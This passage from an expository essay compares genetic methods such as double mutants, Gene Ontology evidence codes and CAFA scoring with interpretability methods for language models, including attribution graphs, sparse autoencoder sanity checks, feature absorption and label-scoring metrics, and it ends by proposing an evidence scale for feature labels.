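The rule reverses for some pathways. Suppose one enzyme turns a colourless substance red and another turns the red substance purple. A flower lacking the first enzyme is colourless, one lacking the second is red, and one lacking both is colourless. The double mutant resembles the mutant for the *earlier* step because the later enzyme has nothing to work on. Geneticists therefore have to know whether each step switches the next on or off, or makes the substance the next step uses, before they can infer the order.

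A trait such as growth is also several steps removed from the molecules. *Emergence and propagation of epistasis in metabolic networks* (Kryazhimskiy, 2021) shows mathematically that weak interactions between mutations can become distorted on the way from a molecular process to the whole organism. Interactions should also depend on the organism's other genes and its environment.

### Co-activation and causal links between features

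The nearest thing to guilt by association in a neural network is co-activation, where two features are active on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. A common measure is pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \ln \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs and the two are independent, both will be active on about 1%. If the real figure is 4%, the PMI is ln 4, or about 1.4. But two features can be active together because both respond to the same input, without either affecting the other.

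In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for causal links by ablating 120 features of Geneformer, using 200 cells, and recording which later features changed. Co-activation had already linked between 91 and 95% of those later features to earlier layers. Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other.

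That conclusion doesn't follow, because nearly every feature was a co-activation target. Each layer has 4,608 features, so the study's own counts give the overlap to expect by chance:

| Layers | All features that are co-activation targets | Causal targets that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The two methods also started from entirely different sets of source features, so the comparison didn't test any link with both methods. It is still unknown whether co-activation predicts causal links in this model.

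A similar doubt applies to the labels. When both features in a causal link had annotations, they shared at least one in 52.9% of cases, which Kendiukhov considers far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms. But some linked features share more than 100 terms. A feature with that many annotations may share one with almost any other feature, just as P53 looks relevant to every process. A fair test would compare the linked pairs with random pairs of features that have equally many annotations.

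Causal tracing shows the direction and sign of a link, which co-activation can't. In 80% of the links, ablating the earlier feature lowered the later one, so the earlier feature normally raises it. (Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory", the reverse of the usual meaning.) A causal link inside the model doesn't necessarily match one in a cell. When Kendiukhov compared the links with Replogle and colleagues' gene-silencing data, the links correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall only 56.4% of the time.

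Another approach is to read links from the weights. Where feature $i$ writes a direction that a later feature $j$ reads, the match between the two gives a direct weight $V_{ij}$. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that many large weights of this kind connect features that are never active together, so those weights never influence the network. They reduced the problem by combining weights with co-activation:

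$$V'_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. This removes many meaningless links but also some real ones. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ is zero and the link disappears. Co-activation would miss the relationship between *ced-9* and *ced-3* for the same reason.

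### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to reach one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the prompt with "Austin".

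**Replacement model.** An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the next layer transforms them. The team therefore trained a *transcoder*, which approximates the outputs of the network's blocks of neurons (the MLPs) using a small number of active features. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of prompts.

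That isn't accurate enough to study a particular answer, so the researchers add the transcoder's errors on the chosen prompt as separate "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the factors that rescale activations. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

**Edges.** With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

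$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight along all the direct routes between the two. With invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4. Their edges are 2.0 and 1.2. If an error node adds 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5.

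**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important nodes, the researchers divide the absolute size of each edge by the total for all edges entering the same target. They then multiply these shares along each path from a node to the output and add the results to get the node's influence. "Texas" supplies 2.0/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 90% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" by this route is 0.9 × 0.57, or 51%. Dropping the least influential nodes usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

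Several features often do the same job on a given prompt. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. The researchers merge such features by hand into a "supernode", because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

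The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by intervening on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. These results fit two separate routes that meet at "say Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

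Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition of 36 and 59 in the same way. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected if separate features supply them. They warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 would fit the model using the remaining 9 twice (9 + 9 = 18), but by the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92 (6 + 6 = 12), and it gave 91.

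These tests confirm the direction of an effect better than its size. The researchers usually push features to negative values, change whole groups at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. In a broader check, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much worse many layers later.

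### Where the graphs explain little

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention accounts for many of the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

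Tracing fails on other prompts for different reasons. When a request for password-stealing software was scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words. The graphs also include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers must know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. They found this out by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

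Later work has mostly reduced the manual labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, also automates the labelling, and it needs no transcoder because it uses the model's own neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that also processes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit. Better groups and labels can't supply a step missing from the graph, so these advances alone probably won't do much to raise the share of prompts explained.

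### Circuits for behaviours nobody named

An attribution graph starts from a prompt that somebody chose. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits without choosing the behaviour in advance. They first developed their method on a known behaviour, subject-verb agreement. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects the choice between, say, "has" and "have", and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold.

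To test a circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything replaced. If the full model scores 2.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the chosen circuit 1.1, the circuit is 50% faithful. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison favors the features, because some of those nodes are SAE errors, each of which contains far more information than a neuron. They also left the first third of the circuit out of the test.

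Marks and colleagues used feature labels to correct a classifier that had learned to identify professions by gender. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender was enough to tell the professions apart. The researchers examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

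For behaviours that nobody has named, they let a program sort the examples:

1. Take many passages from a large collection of text, each with the token that actually comes next.
2. Describe each passage by a list of numbers, such as how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the probability of that token.
3. Cluster passages with similar lists, since the model probably uses similar parts of itself to predict them.
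4. Find a circuit for each cluster by estimating how much removing each feature would lower the probability of the correct token.

This produced thousands of clusters and circuits for Pythia 70M. Many clusters match a recognisable behaviour, such as continuing a numbered list or writing "to" before a verb. But a cluster that appears to capture one behaviour can involve several mechanisms. In the cluster for numbered lists, some features promote the next item in any sequence. Others detect that a label such as "A" preceded a 3 earlier in the text and retrieve the 3, which the sequence features then turn into a 4. The cluster for "to" also has two mechanisms, one for words like "allowed" and one for the objects of verbs and prepositions.

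Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an open problem. The circuits in the public collection have no labels, so the method produces something closer to a gene catalogue than to a set of explanations.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

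Each circuit also had 535.8 interpretations on average. For example, suppose a simplified neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues required the interpretations of connected neurons to be consistent with one another, but this still left 45,543 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

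They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons, so these interventions didn't show which algorithm the network uses.

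Larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check.

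Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants a single explanation could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments choosing by simplicity still left more than one. Stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out.

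The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, but few researchers would call that a rival theory. Running a circuit alone shows only that it *can* compute XOR, and the intact network might get its answer mainly from other parts. The competing algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test on the intact network. In Cummins's terms, a component has a role relative to a correct analysis of a capacity, and here several analyses meet the usual standard of correctness. Researchers who claim that a feature has a particular role should therefore say which rival analyses they tested and rejected.

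### Whether double ablation can order features

Geneticists needed the *ced-9 ced-3* double mutant to find out which gene acts first. In a language model, the order is usually clear from the architecture. Each layer takes its input from earlier layers, so a feature in layer 12 can't affect one in layer 5, except through text the model generates and then takes as input. Two features that take input from the same layer can't affect each other within that layer.

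The order of the layers doesn't show whether an earlier feature A acts through a later feature B. Comparing joint and separate ablations can help, but compensation can distort the comparison. Researchers can test this more directly, in a way geneticists rarely can, by removing A while holding B at its normal value. If removing A alone lowers the score of an answer by 3, and removing it with B held fixed lowers the score by only 1, then 2 of the 3 points of A's effect pass through B.

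Double ablation is most useful where one feature suppresses another, as with familiar names and "can't answer". If the proposed circuit is right, removing these groups of features should have the following results:

| Removed | Question about Michael Jordan | Question about Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers | Declines |
| "Can't answer" | Answers | Makes up an answer |
| "Familiar name" | Declines | Declines |
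| Both | Answers | Makes up an answer |

This is the same pattern as in the worm, with "familiar name" in place of *ced-9* and "can't answer" in place of *ced-3*. The informative test is to ask the question about Jordan with both groups removed. If the model still declined, familiar names must also prevent refusals by some other route. Neither co-activation nor an ordinary attribution graph would reveal this, because "can't answer" is inactive when the model recognises the name.

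The result would be clear only if the ablation removed the features completely. If it only partly removed "can't answer", the model could still decline, much as cells could still die with a weak *ced-3* mutation.

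## Testing whether a feature is real and its label is right

Genes exist whether or not anyone looks for them, but researchers choose how many features an SAE returns, regardless of what the network contains. They therefore need to test whether each feature is real, as well as whether its label is right.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

One control is to label the features of an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations, had a language model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

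In the larger models, labels for the randomised networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which replaced each occurrence of a token with fresh random noise. This suggests that the labels score well because even a random network responds fairly consistently to a given token. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "cat", and the label "cat" will predict when that feature is active. The label correctly describes what activates the feature, but it doesn't show that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

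Heap and colleagues found one measure that separates the two kinds of network better. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on 20 different tokens has an entropy of ln 20, about 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, and stayed lower in randomised networks. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, because entropy was also high in the noise control, where the features meant nothing.

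### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. In the first, every feature kept the random direction it started with. In the second, training could change each feature's direction only if its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only each feature's direction and activation threshold.

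One test edits facts, for example by replacing some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder weights fixed at random |
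|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The rows differ in the type of SAE or in how many features are active at once, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Guessing would score 0.5 in the two middle rows.)

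Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

Most of the close scores come from the version whose directions could move. That version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has turned by 37 degrees, and can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7, so training makes a large difference to how well labels fit. The editing test may also be easy to pass because the program learns which features to swap, so it could assemble a useful set from thousands of directions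 that mean nothing individually.

### Why a "starts with S" feature misses "short"

A feature can also match something real in the network but have the wrong boundaries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features of Gemma 2 2B that track a word's first letter. Feature 6510 of one dictionary is active on most words that start with S, and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the feature's activations that are on S words, and recall, the share of S words that activate it.) But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter.

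Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as feature 6510 normally is, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activations. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from feature 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

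They call this *absorption*, and the SAE's own loss encourages it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $s$ and $t$ of length 1, and the network represents both at strength 1. An SAE can rebuild $s + t$ in two ways:

- Separate features for $s$ and $t$ each have an activation of 1, for a total activity of 2.
- A "short" feature with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a total activity of about 1.41.

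Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty on activity favours the absorbing feature. This happens whenever one thing occurs only with another, as "short" occurs only with an initial S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed it on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing arrangement when one occurred only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

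Reading activating passages can't reveal absorption, because the exceptions are missing from them, but a sensitivity test like Tian and colleagues' can.

### Units that depend on dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features, as researchers had hoped. Using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked how the reconstruction changed. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information and the combined one counted it twice.

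However, a larger dictionary can also combine properties that the network handles separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Sparsity favours the nine combined features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

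They respond to their result by arguing that a unit need not be unique to be useful, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. For example, someone searching for mentions of Einstein would want the combined feature, while someone studying how a model represents nationality would want its parts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence narrows the possible explanations to a group that the tests so far can't distinguish, and that a new kind of test may divide the group. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

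The choice of dictionary therefore does little to undermine claims about prediction and control. Whether adding the Einstein direction makes the model write about Einstein doesn't depend on what other dictionaries contain. But this doesn't show that the network has a single component for Einstein, and it doesn't justify any count of the concepts a network represents.

### How biologists record and test a proposed function

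Gene databases record the kind of evidence behind each function they assign. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups, which range from experiments to automatic annotation. Results from earlier sections illustrate some of them:

| Code | Kind of evidence | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Direct assay | Purified MCU in an artificial membrane produces currents |
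| IMP | Mutant phenotype | Silencing MCU stops mitochondria from taking up calcium |
| IGI | Genetic interaction | Cells survive in worms that lack both *ced-9* and *ced-3* |
| IPI | Physical interaction | Pulling INTS10 out of cells brings C7orf26 with it |
| ISO | Orthology | A curator copies a function from a mouse gene to its human ortholog |
| IEA | Automatic annotation | A program assigns a function |

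The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes* explains that these codes let users separate gene functions confirmed in a laboratory from those inferred by comparison. The codes don't rank annotations by quality, and Gene Ontology's curators warn against using them that way. For example, an RNAi experiment that silenced the wrong gene can get the same code as a sound one.

The codes also don't measure how often a prediction method is right. Biologists measure that in a contest called CAFA, the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation. The organisers release protein sequences, and teams predict their functions by a deadline. Over the following months or years, experimenters establish some of the functions, and the organisers score the predictions against those. Teams can't train their methods on the answers because nobody knows them before the deadline.

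The main score in the first three rounds, which *A large-scale assessment of sequence database search tools* defines, is

$$F_{\max} = \max_t \frac{2\,P(t)\,R(t)}{P(t) + R(t)}$$

$P(t)$ and $R(t)$ are the precision and recall of the predictions that a method makes with a confidence of at least $t$. Suppose a method predicts five functions for a protein, and experiments have confirmed three of those functions and one that the method missed. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and the score at this threshold is 0.67. If a later experiment confirms a fourth prediction, precision and recall both become 4/5, and the score rises to 0.80 although the method hasn't changed. A contest that closes early can therefore score a method too low because experiments haven't yet confirmed some of its correct predictions.

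Reports on two rounds appeared in June 2026. In *On the state of protein function prediction*, Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) compare 148 methods from 70 groups, scored over five years on 46,205 proteins. Predictions had clearly improved since the second round, though several older methods still ranked in the top ten in many evaluations. In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) report that predictions in the fifth round were better than in any earlier round. They credit protein language models, accurate protein structure prediction and the growing number of experimental annotations. Both papers report that methods are poor at predicting additional functions for a protein when some are already known. A sixth round opened in October 2025.

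*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that repeats the scoring with each database release, about every eight weeks. The server runs every method as a sealed package without access to later data. It also runs simple baselines, including one that gives every protein the same list of functions, ranked by how common they are.

The current leader, PROTEA, scored 0.477 out of 1 on proteins with no previously known function. For proteins with some known functions, the best score among the leading methods was 0.230. Similarity search alone, a long-used annotation method, scored 0.324 across all settings, compared with 0.391 for the full PROTEA system.

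### Four scores for one label

Interpretability researchers can get new answers immediately by running new texts and interventions. They get the same protection as CAFA's organisers if they fix the label before choosing the tests. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a label in four ways, the same four that Ognev and colleagues used for their shared dictionary.

*Clarity* measures how well the feature's activation separates texts that a language model has written to fit the label from random texts. It equals $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random text. A share of 90% gives a clarity of 0.8, and a share of 50%, the level of chance, gives 0.

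*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural texts, which a language model has sorted into those that fit the label and those that don't.

*Purity* measures whether texts that don't fit the label also activate the feature strongly. The program ranks the natural texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that fits the label, it calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that fit, and purity is the average of these shares. If three texts fit and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, so purity is 0.92.

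*Faithfulness* tests the effect. The model continues random texts while the program sets the feature to various strengths, and a language model judges how many continuations contain the labelled concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\text{best}} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

$R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is at zero, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest share at any strength. An increase from 10% to 40% gives 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

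Several scores together help show what is wrong with a label. One feature had the label "belt" but was active on phrases like "under someone's belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word. Clarity was low because texts written about belts in general rarely contain the idiom.

For a dictionary of about 16,000 features of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues' labels averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness, 0.69 for purity and only 0.17 for faithfulness. All four averages were lower for a dictionary four times as large, perhaps because its narrower features are harder to describe. In another comparison, labels based on the tokens a feature promotes scored 0.29 for faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for labels based on the passages that activate it, but they scored lower on the other three measures.

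The low faithfulness scores don't all reflect bad labels. The formula counts only increases, so a feature that suppresses a concept can score zero even if its label is perfect. The formula can also inflate scores, because it takes the best result across several strengths, which gives an ineffective feature several chances to look effective.

### Checking against a known answer

Where researchers already understand a circuit, they can compare an SAE with what the circuit uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the circuit depends on three facts about the sentence: the name to produce, the repeated name and which of them comes first. For each possible value of each fact, Makelov and colleagues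 computed a "supervised" feature from labelled sentences. For example,

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a\,]$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sentences. Adding the three relevant features to the overall average gives an approximation of the activations for any sentence.

They then put the supervised features and the SAE's features through the same tests. These check whether the model can do the task from the reconstruction alone, whether it fails without the reconstruction, whether changing a few features makes it produce another name, and whether the features' labels agree with their effects. An SAE can pass with directions that differ from the supervised ones, so the comparison doesn't assume that only one set of units is right. Features from some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind could be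 used to edit the names about as well as the supervised features. But the method requires someone to have found the relevant facts already, which rules it out for most features in a dictionary.

Researchers can also test a method on artificial data whose true features they know. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of features. When all directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a similarity above 0.8 counted as a match. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the activations contained enough information to recover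 nearly all of them.

When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, the fourth type recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the features are right.

The percentages may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder, because the directions in their artificial data occur independently. But the artificial data are also unusually crowded, with 20 directions present in 100 dimensions, while their typical SAE for the Gemma layer had 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions.

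Researchers can also plant circuits by hand, as Chris Olah's team did when they set the weights of a curve detector. A method that can't recover a circuit from weights whose purpose is known is unlikely to do better on trained weights.

### Testing thousands of features at once

In a large dictionary, some features will seem to match a concept by chance, even if none represents it. Suppose researchers look for a "deception" feature among 73,728 features, the size of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma. They use 100 texts, half of them deceptive. A feature that is active on a random half of the texts will sort about 50 correctly, but the best of 73,728 such features will probably sort about 71. If the researchers accept every feature with a *p*-value below 0.05, about 3,700 of these random features will pass.

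The strictest common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/73,728, or about 7 in 10 million. This excludes nearly all false positives, but also many features with weak but real effects. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false. At a threshold of 0.0001, about 7 useless features pass by chance. If 100 features pass, around 7% of them are false, which is acceptable for a shortlist.

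Testing the winning feature on new texts also shows whether it won by chance, since the accuracy of a feature that did will fall back to about 50%. But a random direction can also pass this test. A concept such as deception changes the activations along many directions, so among tens of thousands of random directions, some will really correlate with it and stay accurate on new texts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is why random directions detected concepts as well as trained ones did. The appropriate control is the best feature from an equally large random dictionary.

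### A scale of evidence for feature labels

Joshi and colleagues rank evidence about networks in three levels. A label that predicts when a feature is active shows an association. An ablation shows the effect of an intervention. A claim about what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention needs stronger evidence still. Results at one level don't support claims at the next, though researchers often write as if they did.

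The proposed scale below combines this ladder, the evidence codes and the controls described above. It is not an established standard. Trigger, effect and role each get their own grade, just as the Gene Ontology records a protein's activity separately from the process it contributes to.

| Grade | Trigger | Effect or role |
|---|---|---|
| 0, assigned | Nobody has tested the label, or somebody copied it from another model | The same |
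| 1, consistent | The label fits known activating passages and excludes random texts | The label fits the tokens that the feature promotes |
| 2, predictive | It predicts activation on new texts, including near misses and unusual forms | It predicts the result of removing or amplifying the feature on new inputs |
| 3, controlled | Features of a random network or dictionary do clearly worse, allowing for the number tested | Random directions or equally active features don't have the same effect |
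| 4, discriminating | A test rules out a named rival trigger | A test rules out a named rival effect or role |

Each grade needs a note of the inputs tested, because a careful experiment on one word doesn't establish a general rule. It also helps to record whether the feature recurs in dictionaries trained from different random seeds, and whether an independent group has repeated the result. The pharmacologists' committee asks for the same independent replication for ligands. A label copied to a new model goes back to grade 0, which should slow the spread of errors like those Schnoes and colleagues found in protein databases.

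Feature 1085, the one active on "short", shows why the grades should be separate:

| Claim | Grade | Evidence | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: variants of "short" | 1 | Activating passages on Neuronpedia | Forms such as "short" and "SHORT" |
| Effect: makes S more likely when the model names the first letter | 4 | Ablating it has a far larger effect than ablating any other feature, and the effect disappears without the S direction | One word |
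| Role: how later components use the S direction to name the letter | 0 | An ablation of this feature doesn't identify those components | None |

The second ablation ruled out the possibility that some other part of the feature, such as the word's meaning, was responsible. An automatic pipeline would probably label this feature "short" and stop there, although the evidence for its effect on spelling is better than the evidence for that label. Texts with "shirt" and "brief" would properly test what activates the feature, and repeating the ablation on "SHORT" would show whether the effect extends beyond a single token.
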